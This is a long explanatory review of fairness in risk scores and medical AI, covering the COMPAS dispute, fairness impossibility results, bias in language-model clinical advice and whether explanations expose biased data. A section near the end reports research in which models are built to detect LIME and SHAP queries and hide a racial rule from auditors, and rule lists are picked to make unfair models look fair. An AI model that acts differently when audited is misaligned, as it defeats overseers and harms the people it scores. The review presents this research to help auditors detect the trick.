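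A network's ability to detect race doesn't prove that it uses race to diagnose disease. Researchers often test for this by keeping a trained diagnostic network fixed and adding a new final layer that predicts race. When Yang and colleagues did this with CheXzero, the new layer identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, while radiologists did little better than guessing. But Glocker and colleagues point out that the original final layer may ignore the information the new one uses. They compare this to a network that sorts coloured shapes, which may use the same measurements to recognise both shape and colour without letting shape influence its answer about colour. The test can therefore only rule out the use of race, which it does when the new layer fails to predict it.

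Deleting information sometimes helps. In the example of the two groups with equal reoffending, a model that couldn't tell the groups apart would give everyone a risk of 15%. That is half the true figure, but people who behave alike would get the same score. If the developer added home district as an input, the model would predict arrests better but rank people less accurately by their actual risk of offending. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of inputs affects the care management problem. The common practice of adding every input that improves accuracy is risky when the label is a proxy.

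In other cases, deleting information such as skin tone does harm. An oximeter reading of 93% is more worrying in a patient with dark skin, and a model trained on reliable blood tests could learn this only if its data included skin tone.

### Do language models give different people different advice?

Large language models learn from enormous quantities of text, some of it by doctors and officials whose decisions were biased. Companies then train the models further, partly on people's ratings of their answers, and this training can weaken, hide or reverse a bias. According to Young and Matthews, early research found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended different pain treatment depending on the patient's race and gender. Commercial models from 2023 repeated debunked beliefs about racial differences in the body, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predicted higher costs and longer hospital stays for White patients.

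Those models are now obsolete, and recent results on pain are much better. Young and Matthews gave 17 models 56 written cases and changed only the patient's race and sex, which they either stated or suggested through a name. They ran some models with several settings and made 1,386 comparisons with a White man who had the same symptoms. About 69 of these would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so they corrected for the number of comparisons. No difference remained significant. When they corrected for each model separately, a few did, and these favoured Black patients.

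The evidence is stronger for pain ratings than for drug decisions. The research ruled out differences of more than one point on a 10-point scale in the ratings, but its first part could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity. The White man received the higher opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another.

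Audits of emergency triage have produced more worrying figures. In earlier work by the same two researchers, changing the patient's sex altered 9.9% to 43.8% of the answers from five commercial models. These figures are hard to interpret because models also change their answers when nothing in the question changes. In another audit that Young and Matthews cite, six models did so in 2.5% to 23.7% of repeated trials. If a model changes 20% of its answers when the patient's sex changes and 18% when the same question is repeated, very little of the 20% is evidence of bias. The direction of the changes matters too. If they help women as often as they harm them, the model is unreliable rather than biased against women.

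Poverty may now affect triage advice more than race does. Young and Matthews describe an audit that checked models' answers against what later happened to the patients. In that audit, mentioning homelessness, drug use or a psychiatric history led to harmful changes in priority, while mentioning race, language or insurance did not.

Further training may also have made some models overcorrect for bias. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) tested models that help people choose a doctor and found that they slightly favoured women and members of minorities. It suggests that excessive fairness training is a more likely cause than the original training text, since human patients have tended to show the opposite preference. The models never mentioned the doctor's identity when giving their reasons.

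Models may handle race most easily when it is stated openly, because companies train them to be careful with it. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) looked instead at what models infer from the way a person writes. Answers varied with the user's apparent identity in every area tested, including medical advice, legal information, eligibility for government benefits and salary recommendations. The models applied different standards to different ethnic groups when deciding whether to recommend medical help.

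The models in that research are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. A model can reasonably adapt its wording to the reader, for example by using shorter sentences for someone still learning English. But two tenants with the same lease have the same rights, and neither is likely to see the other's answer.

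## Can a risk score be fair to two groups with different recorded reoffending rates?

A risk score can pass some common tests of fairness for both groups, but it can't pass all of them unless it predicts perfectly. If its warnings are equally reliable for both groups, its error rates will differ between them. This conflict explains much of the dispute over whether COMPAS is biased against Black defendants, in which both sides analysed the same people and reached opposite conclusions.

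### One set of defendants, two conclusions

In 2014, police in Florida arrested Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old, after she and a friend took a child's bicycle and scooter and dropped them. The previous summer, they had arrested Vernon Prater, a White 41-year-old with armed robbery convictions, for shoplifting $86.35 worth of tools. COMPAS gave Borden a score of 8 and Prater a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, while Prater was serving eight years for stealing electronics from a warehouse. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) opened *Machine Bias*, their investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, with these two cases and argued that the software was biased against Black people.

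The argument relies on data from Broward County because two cases can't establish a pattern. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of people assessed before trial in 2013 and 2014 and searched court records for new arrests within two years. They treated any medium or high score (5 or more) as a flag. The table gives their results for 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants. The *false negative rate* is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool did not flag.

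| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the two error rates. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been flagged. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion of racial bias, arguing that the scores were about equally accurate for both races and that flagged defendants of either race were about equally likely to be arrested again.

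Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three criminal justice researchers outside the company, also defended COMPAS in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They compared Black and White defendants in the same risk category. Among those rated low, 35% of Black and 29% of White defendants were arrested again. The figures were 56% and 53% for medium, and 75% and 73% for high. A judge who saw "high" on a report could therefore expect about the same likelihood of a new arrest whether the defendant was Black or White.

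### How well did ProPublica's analysis hold up?

ProPublica's data contained an error that neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues noticed. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had removed people with less than two years of records only if they had no new arrest, which left 998 too many people with a new arrest in the data. Removing them lowers the base rates to 43% for Black defendants and 30% for White defendants. It also lowers the positive predictive values, the share of flagged defendants who were arrested again, to 55% and 49%. ProPublica's main finding still holds because the false positive rates depend only on people without a new arrest, and so do not change.

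Flores and colleagues objected that ProPublica studied COMPAS scores for defendants awaiting trial, although the tool's makers designed its recidivism scales for people on probation or parole. But Broward County used the scores before trial, so this is a criticism of the county at least as much as of the reporters.

They also objected to combining medium and high scores. When they flagged only high scores, the false positive rates were 14% for Black defendants and 5% for White defendants. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* pointed out that this makes the disparity starker, since the Black rate is about three times the White rate. But the gap narrows from about 20 percentage points to 9, because far fewer people are flagged. The higher cut-off misses 62% of the Black defendants and 80% of the White defendants who were arrested again.

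ProPublica's weakest claim was that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score even after accounting for age, sex, criminal history and later arrests. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) argue in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that COMPAS scores fall steeply with age among the young and more slowly later, so an analysis that assumes a straight-line relationship can mistake the effect of youth for an effect of race. ProPublica's published table instead sorts people into three age bands, which have a similar weakness because they treat an 18-year-old like a 24-year-old. Only Northpointe has the formula needed to settle the question.

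In ProPublica's own table, 63% of Black defendants with higher scores were arrested again, compared with 59% of White defendants with higher scores. ProPublica was therefore wrong to say, in one of its replies, that a White defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black one. Its reason was that a higher score raised the odds of a new arrest by more for White defendants, but they started from lower odds.

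### Why both sides could be right

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that the base rate and the three measures in the table are mathematically related. Let p be the base rate, FPR the false positive rate, FNR the false negative rate and PPV the positive predictive value.

1. The tool correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group.
2. For every correct flag, there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones. If PPV is 60%, that means two wrong flags for every three correct ones.
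3. All the wrong flags fall on people without a new arrest, who make up 1 − p of the group.

Multiplying the first two quantities and dividing by the third gives

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups. In a group with a base rate of 50%, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 40%. In a group with a base rate of 30%, it is 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.6, or about 17%.

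| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Without a new arrest | 500 | 700 |
| Of these, flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Flags that are right | 300 of 500 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

The first group has more correct flags, so it also has more wrong ones. Because it has fewer people who do not reoffend, a larger share of them are wrongly flagged. The calculation does not depend on race or on how the tool works, so the result would be the same with a secret formula or a public points sheet.

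If an institution reduces the first group's false positive rate to 17% and still requires 60% of flags to be correct, the tool can flag only 129 of the 500 people with a new arrest, so it misses 74% of them instead of 40%. Chouldechova found that the same adjustment for Black defendants in Broward County would raise their false negative rate from 28% to around 70%. A better tool might achieve a 40% false negative rate and a 17% false positive rate in both groups, but then 78% of its flags would be correct in the first group and 60% in the second.

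Moving the cut-off for everyone doesn't equalise the two groups' error rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulated a score that meant the same thing in two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At every shared cut-off, the first group had more false positives and fewer false negatives. Separate cut-offs can equalise the error rates, but then two people with the same score can be treated differently because of their group.

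### The result for scores in general

Chouldechova's relation applies once somebody has turned the score into a yes-or-no flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** of the people in each group with a score of 30%, 30% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.
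- **Balance for the positive class:** people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. One can see why in a few lines. Call the average score of people with the outcome x and that of everyone else y, and suppose both are the same in each group. The average score in a group is then px + (1 − p)y, and calibration requires this to equal p. Rearranging gives

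y ÷ (1 − x) = p ÷ (1 − p)

The left side is the same for both groups, so p must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x is 1 and y is 0.

Neither exception helps a court much. No tool predicts crime perfectly, and equal base rates guarantee only that some score meets the conditions. One such score gives everyone the same number, so it can't distinguish people by risk. Accepting approximate fairness doesn't solve the problem either, because a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

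Later researchers have mostly found further conflicts. *On Fairness and Calibration* showed that a calibrated score can equalise one error rate, but that the result is no better than randomising some of an existing tool's predictions. This would be hard to justify to a defendant whose low score the software had replaced at random. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that equal error rates also conflict with a weaker form of calibration.

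Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, found a way to avoid the conflict between fairness criteria if penalties affect how people behave. An institution could first equalise the error rates and then adjust the penalties until both groups offend at the same rate. But this may mean giving people in different groups different penalties for the same result, which a criminal court could hardly do openly on the basis of race.

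The theorem applies to any way of assigning risk, including a judge's intuition, so none of this is a reason to return to judges' unaided predictions. Both Chouldechova and Flores et al. cite research in which statistical tools predicted more accurately than professionals. Judges' error rates are harder to measure because judges seldom record their predictions as numbers.

### Should a score mean the same thing for everyone?

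One argument for calibration is that a judge should be able to interpret a score without knowing the defendant's race. If a 7 meant a 60% risk for one group and 40% for another, a judge who wanted to be accurate would have reason to treat the groups differently.

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that institutions should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one cut-off to everybody. When two groups' true risks differ, equalising their error rates often means treating some low-risk members of one group as high-risk and some high-risk members of the other as low-risk. The same reasoning can justify using sex as an input. In Broward County, 61% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women, so a "high" rating overstated the women's risk. This supports the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision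 in *Loomis* to allow the use of gender.

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), Brian Hedden goes further and argues that no statistical measure except perhaps calibration is necessary for fairness. Suppose people in two rooms hold coins marked with their true chance of landing heads. In the first room, half the coins have a 90% chance and half have 10%. In the second, half have 60% and half have 40%. A program reads each mark, ignores the room, and predicts heads whenever the chance is above 50%. No one could make better predictions, and half the coins in each room land heads. Yet among the coins that land tails, the program wrongly predicted heads for 10% in the first room and 40% in the second.

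The example shows that unequal error rates do not prove unfairness. It gives less reason to think COMPAS is fair, because nobody can directly observe a defendant's true risk, and a score may be better at recognising safe people in one group than in the other. A reply to Hedden, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, contends that the argument does not apply to most machine learning systems in use today. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that not even calibration is necessary for fairness, because we don't regard a lack of it as unfair bias in ordinary hiring.

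A score can also easily be calibrated without treating people well. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If both races default equally often within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still use them to turn away creditworthy minority applicants who live in poorer areas. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) found that ordinary training tends to produce calibration without any effort to be fair. A vendor's report that a score is calibrated is therefore little evidence that the vendor took care to make it fair.

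### Should innocent people face the same risk of a flag?

Defendants who will not reoffend have done nothing to deserve being flagged as high risk, whatever other members of their group do. If a tool flags 45% of such defendants in one group and 23% in the other, the first group bears more of the harm from its mistakes.

When a flag leads to a harsher penalty, unequal false positive rates lead to unequal average penalties among people who do not reoffend. Chouldechova showed that the average difference between the groups is the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. If a flag added 12 months in custody, Black defendants in Broward County with no new arrest would serve about 2.6 months more, on average, than White ones. Chouldechova thinks that equalising the error rates and letting the flags differ in reliability may be better in at least some cases.

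This argument is persuasive about harm, but a judge can't apply it directly. Nobody knows at the hearing which defendants will reoffend, so the judge can only act on what the flag indicates about the defendant in court. Equal error rates are more useful to a legislature deciding whether to adopt a tool, because it has to consider everyone the tool will affect.

Another option is to flag the same share of each group, which is known as statistical parity. This suits hiring or university admissions, where being flagged brings a benefit that an institution may want to share evenly. It is hard to defend for risk scores, because even a perfect predictor would flag different shares of the two groups whenever their base rates differed.

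### What if the arrest records are wrong?

Every measure so far uses new arrests as a stand-in for new crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so some people counted as false positives had probably reoffended without getting caught.

Unrecorded reoffending can hide bias from a fairness test. The table of 1,000 people lists 120 people in the second group as wrongly flagged. Suppose 60 of them did reoffend but escaped arrest, while police caught everyone who reoffended in the first group. The flags would then be right 80% of the time in the second group and 60% in the first. The records would still show 60% for both, so the tool would pass the test that Northpointe relied on. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) used two real criminal justice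 datasets and found that even small biases in arrest records could cast doubt on a conclusion about fairness.

Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests for violent crime instead, because researchers believe these depend less on how closely police watch a group. But violent crime is rarer, which makes flags less reliable. In Broward County, only 20% of the flags for violence were right. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) argues that, with the information available, no tool can make its flags usefully reliable for such rare outcomes, whichever measure of fairness it satisfies. Courts may therefore have to choose between a less biased label and one they can predict well enough to act on.

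### Saying which kind of fairness, and why

To justify using a score because it is fair, an official has to say which measure of fairness it meets and why that measure suits the decision. This choice can't be made statistically. Penn and Patty point out that equalising the error rates may benefit one group while equalising the reliability of the flags may benefit another, and that the measures themselves do not specify "whose errors matter".

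An explanation of one person's score doesn't give this reason either. It might show that youth and prior arrests raised the score, but error rates describe whole groups. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, although anyone could understand it. They want courts to insist on transparent models first, partly because people can argue more productively about the fairness of a formula they can see.

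The right measure also depends on what the score is for. Louisiana's TIGER score was meant to direct prisoners to counselling and training. For that purpose, a false positive means a man spends some time in a class he didn't need. A false negative is more serious because someone who would have benefited is overlooked, so the state should compare the groups' false negative rates. Once the state used the same score to cancel parole hearings, a man could lose his chance of release because of a false positive, so it became more important to compare false positive rates.

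## Does an explanation show that a model learned from biased data?

An explanation can reveal biased training data if it shows the model relying on something that an informed reader knows to be wrong. It usually can't reveal bias in the labels, because a faithful explanation of a model trained on them looks sensible. Some post hoc explanations are also unfaithful, so they can hide a real fault or suggest one that isn't there.

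### When the explanation exposes the fault

The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to die came from an American project in the mid-1990s. The researchers wanted to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method they tried, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another method produced rules that people could read, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of death.

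*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project then rejected the neural networks. The researchers knew how to correct the asthma error, but they worried about similar errors that they couldn't see. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive care, a network might have learned to recommend sending them home. They chose logistic regression, in which anyone can see the weight on asthma and change it.

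Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on the records of 14,199 patients from one of the project's datasets. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, which is much harder to read. The additive model also predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, and its curves showed the same pattern for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

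A doctor can repair such a model by deleting or redrawing the asthma curve. But deleting it treats asthma as harmless, and the data can't show how much risk to add when redrawing it, because most of the patients with asthma had received intensive care.

The researchers noticed the error because it contradicted what doctors already knew. If intensive care had only reduced the death rate of asthma patients to the average, the curve would have been flat and few readers would have questioned it, but the model would still have underestimated the danger of sending these patients home.

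*Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) describes research in which LIME, an explanation method, revealed bias in several models that predicted reoffending by juveniles.

Researchers may need more than an explanation to be sure that an image model is faulty. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built models to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays the same way other teams had. The 408 positive images came mostly from figures in scientific papers, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. A model could therefore score well by recognising where an image came from. The models lost half of their predictive performance when the researchers tested them on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

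Heat maps then suggested that the networks were often using the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, as well as arrows, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. To check, the researchers swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The marker from the positive image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

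Joseph Janizek, one of the researchers, told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that a model might appear to behave well on a few X-rays, and that the problems became clear only across many. A radiologist who sees one heat map at a time would be unlikely to notice the pattern.

### When the explanation is faithful and the fault stays hidden

Suppose two 22-year-old men have each committed three offences. Police watch the first man's district closely and have arrested him twice, but they have arrested the second man only once. A model trained to predict re-arrest might produce the feature attributions below (the figures are invented).

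| | First man | Second man |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk of re-arrest | 15% | 15% |
| Prior arrests | +8 (two arrests) | +1 (one arrest) |
| Age 22 | +6 | +6 |
| Has a job | −3 | −3 |
| **Predicted risk** | **26%** | **19%** |

Every line of the explanation looks reasonable and can accurately describe the model. Prior arrests predict re-arrest, and a judge would expect them to count. The explanation leaves out how closely police watch each district, because that is not an input. If the model used home district as an input, a reader might at least ask why it mattered.

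A model trained on medical costs can produce an equally reassuring explanation. Suppose two 61-year-old women have the same four chronic conditions, but one has no car and missed several appointments last year.

| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted cost | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Four chronic conditions | +$2,500 | +$2,500 |
| Last year's costs | +$3,000 | +$800 |
| Age 61 | +$500 | +$500 |
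| **Predicted cost** | **$11,000** | **$8,800** |

If a care program accepts patients with a predicted cost above $10,000, only the first woman gets in. A doctor could easily take the second woman's lower spending to mean that her health is stable. Obermeyer and colleagues found this kind of bias by comparing the scores with patients' actual health, which the explanation does not show.

An interpretable model has the same limitation, because a points sheet doesn't show which offences the police missed.

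*Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging* (2021) points out that explanations based on input features can't trace discrimination back to the training data. It proposes identifying the training records that contribute most to the bias, which in a loan model might be those of unmarried women who own houses. This could work well if the errors are concentrated in one part of the data, but it is less promising if every record uses the same proxy label, such as arrests in place of offences, because removing some arrest records doesn't reveal the offences that went undetected.

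### When the explanation highlights the wrong thing

Researchers can test whether explanations reveal shortcuts by planting shortcuts in the training data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. They gave every training image in one category a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. For example, they put the tag on every hand X-ray in the pre-puberty category.

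They counted a model as faulty only if adding the mark to other images changed its prediction to the marked category more than 85% of the time. They then compared each heat map with an ideal map that highlighted only the planted mark. On their scale, a resemblance of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is strong. The table gives the results for hand X-rays that contained the mark.

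| Heat map method | Model relies on the tag | Model ignores the tag | Model relies on the blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they also highlighted it to a fair extent when the model did not. They were poor at revealing the blur, even though the model relied on it heavily.

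The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a model that identifies dog breeds. Without an explanation, the median rating for a faulty model was 4 out of 5. It fell to 3 with each of the three kinds of explanation, so people became more cautious but did not clearly reject the model. When the researchers warned participants about possible shortcuts, the median rating fell to 2 only among those using a concept test. A concept test measures whether a model responds to a feature the user has chosen, such as a hospital tag, so it can't reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

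*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation at this task and concludes, more optimistically, that some may help detect unknown shortcuts.

More recent evidence on heat maps is discouraging. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images in one version of the training data, on half of each in a second, and on none in a third. The networks trained on the first version used the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer indicated the animal.

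All five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three cases, even for networks that had never seen one in training. Whether a test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the maps gave that area, compared with at most 3% for whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly respond to conspicuous shapes, much as a simple edge detector does.

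They want researchers to re-examine earlier successes with these methods. The heat maps in the COVID-19 research may have highlighted side markers partly because bright letters stand out on an X-ray. Swapping the markers changed the prediction, which is much stronger evidence that the model relied on them. *RoentMod* (2025) uses synthetic changes to chest X-rays to look for shortcuts, partly because experts would otherwise have to review large sets of heat maps by hand.

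*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes that an explanation may not reveal a shortcut in every image, even if the model uses it consistently, and summarises many maps by the parts of the image they highlight. Such summaries may make patterns easier to see, but if the individual maps respond mainly to conspicuous shapes, combining them will not correct this. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) studies how a trained model's reliance on shortcuts varies from one image to another. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out that some shortcuts are invisible to people.

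### When someone wants the model to look fair

An institution or vendor may have a reason to hide bias. LIME and SHAP query a model with altered cases, many of which don't resemble any real person. A dishonest developer can therefore build a model that distinguishes these cases from real ones and hides its bias when an explanation method queries it, but still produces biased results when a court uses it.

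In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) used ProPublica's data on 6,172 defendants in Broward County to show that an explanation can hide a model's bias. They wrote a rule that rated every African American defendant as high risk and everyone else as low risk, and built one model designed to hide that rule from LIME. The model followed the rule for every defendant in the test data, but LIME identified an irrelevant, made-up factor as the main reason every time.

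SHAP was harder to deceive than LIME. Two versions of the attack designed for SHAP stopped race from ranking as the most important feature for 84% and 67% of defendants. The version designed for LIME did not deceive SHAP, so an auditor who uses both methods has a better chance of noticing something wrong. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against such attacks.

Fairwashing means giving the false impression that a model respects ethical values, and it doesn't require changing the model. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) searched for short rule lists that imitated an unfair model but looked fairer, then picked a convenient one to present as the explanation.

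| | Recidivism | Income above $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups compared | Race | Sex |
| Gap between groups in the model's predictions | 17 points | 13 points |
| Gap in the rule list's predictions | 8 points | 6 points |
| Cases where the list and the model agree | 75% | 91% |

Race ranked fifth in importance in the recidivism model but thirteenth in the rule list. The list gave a different answer from the model for one defendant in four, so an auditor who asked how often the two agreed would have reason to be suspicious. The income example is more worrying because 91% agreement sounds convincing.

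A simple relation explains how this can happen. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, proved that

gap in the explanation − gap in the model = average error in group A − average error in group B

where the gap is group A's rate of positive predictions minus group B's, and an error is the explanation's prediction minus the model's. Suppose a model flags 40 of 100 people in group A and 20 of 100 in group B. A simplified explanation wrongly clears 8 of the flagged people in group A and wrongly flags 4 people in group B. It then shows rates of 32% and 24%, so the gap appears to be 8 points instead of 20. The explanation still agrees with the model for 188 of the 200 people, or 94%.

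Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that a misleading explanation can also work for people outside the group it was built for, which makes it harder to detect. They suggest calculating how fair or unfair a model can look under explanations that match it closely. If the range is wide, an auditor should give little weight to the one explanation the vendor chose.

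Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that this weakness affects every post hoc method that treats the model as a black box, and that observational data can't establish whether explanations are fair without assumptions about cause and effect. These demonstrations show what is possible and aren't evidence that any court's vendor has done it, but they are a good reason for a regulator to ask for the model itself and not just explanations of it.

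### When the explanation is less faithful for some groups

An explanation produced in good faith can be accurate for most people but inaccurate for one group. Balagopalan and colleagues measured how often LIME's simplified models agreed with neural networks trained on four datasets. The table shows how far agreement for the worst-served group fell below the average.

| Prediction | Groups | Shortfall |
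|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam | Race | 21.4 points |
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 6.9 points |
| Reoffending | Race | 0.9 points |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 0.8 points |

The shortfalls for reoffending and intensive care were small, so this evidence doesn't show a general problem in courts or hospitals. But some other methods did worse on the same data. When a short decision tree imitated a logistic regression for intensive care patients, the two models' agreement, on a measure based on AUC, differed by 8.1 points between men and women.

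SHAP's explanations showed no gaps between groups when they used every input, but gaps appeared when the researchers limited them to fewer inputs. That is a drawback because people find shorter explanations easier to read. The group with the worst explanations was not always the smallest, and training the explanations on balanced data helped only in some cases. A hospital can't assume that using every input or balancing the data has solved the problem, so it needs the vendor to report faithfulness separately for each group.

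### Questioning the label

Before looking at any explanation, an institution can ask what the label records and under what conditions. With the pneumonia data, asking what care the patients received could have exposed the asthma problem before anyone trained a model. Caruana (2022) notes that the unrepaired model suits health insurers, who want to predict outcomes under existing care, but not doctors deciding whom to treat.

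Researchers can also compare the label with a second measure of what they care about, such as diagnoses instead of costs. This comparison reveals a poor proxy that both accuracy tests and explanations would miss. It fails if no better measure exists, as with undetected crime, or if both measures have the same error, as two oximeters might.

Changing the label can also rule out an explanation for poor results. DeGrave and colleagues wondered whether their networks did badly in Spain because some patients there had tested positive without visible signs of COVID-19 on their X-rays. When they counted only the cases in which a radiologist had noted such signs, performance still dropped.

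### Comparing results by group

Whatever LIME or SHAP showed, an auditor could simply count high-risk ratings by race and find that Slack and colleagues' disguised model flagged nearly all the Black defendants and hardly anyone else. Comparing error rates between groups can also reveal that a model misses more disease in women or in patients on Medicaid, even if no one understands how the model works.

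The groups can also differ in something other than demographics, such as treatment. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) points out that many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a chest drain, because doctors took the image after treatment. Suppose a model finds 90 of 100 collapsed lungs in patients with a drain but only 55 of 100 in patients without one. Its overall rate of about 73% doesn't show that it does worse on patients without a drain, who are the ones who still need the diagnosis.

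This check works only if the data show who belongs to the relevant group and the test set includes enough of its members. If a model misses 10 of 40 sick patients in a small group, the measured miss rate is 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 13% to 41%. The check also requires correct labels, so it can't detect bias in arrest records.

### Testing at a new site

Testing at another hospital exposed the COVID-19 shortcuts because the networks had learned details specific to their training images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also warns that a model's performance can drop sharply in a new setting, especially for minority groups.

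A model's poor performance doesn't show what caused it. DeGrave and colleagues had to rule out other explanations, including that their networks were too complex. They tested simpler models, which also lost performance at the new site.

A good result on data from new hospitals can also be misleading, because some shortcuts work there too. The COVID-19 networks used differences in how patients were positioned, which appeared in both datasets. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex in images from new hospitals. If more men than women have the disease at both sites, a network could use sex as a clue and still pass the test. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance, so even the half that remained on the new hospitals' data was partly due to shortcuts.

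Testing a model at a new site does not reveal a label problem if the new site has the same problem. A model that predicts costs may work just as well at a second hospital where poorer patients also miss appointments.

### Documenting and testing the dataset

Good documentation can reveal a shortcut before anyone trains a model. A reader who knew that the positive COVID-19 images came from published figures and the negative ones from a single hospital would see the problem. DeGrave and colleagues therefore want developers to routinely report how patients, hospitals and image processing differ within a dataset.

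Documentation can also make a dataset look safer than it is. DeGrave and colleagues built a second dataset in which the positive and negative images came from the same region of Spain and the same research team. They expected models trained on it to learn fewer shortcuts, but these models also did badly on images from outside the dataset.

Researchers can also test the data directly. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs that each try to separate positive from negative X-rays using a single irrelevant property, such as sharpness or contrast. If one succeeds, a diagnostic model could use the same property. The programs found both shortcuts in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This method can detect only the shortcuts that someone has built a program to find.

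Collecting more images does not necessarily help, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*. The paper offers free software that checks large collections and selects images for people to review. Such software can find a badly cropped scan or an unusual annotation, but not a disease that the original radiologist missed.

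## Do explanations help clinicians decide better?

Clinicians often say they trust an AI tool more when it explains its output, but seeing an explanation with the AI's answer makes their diagnoses little more accurate than seeing the answer alone. Few experiments have tested whether explanations help clinicians notice when the AI is wrong, and most of those found that explanations didn't help.

### Heat maps on a biased model

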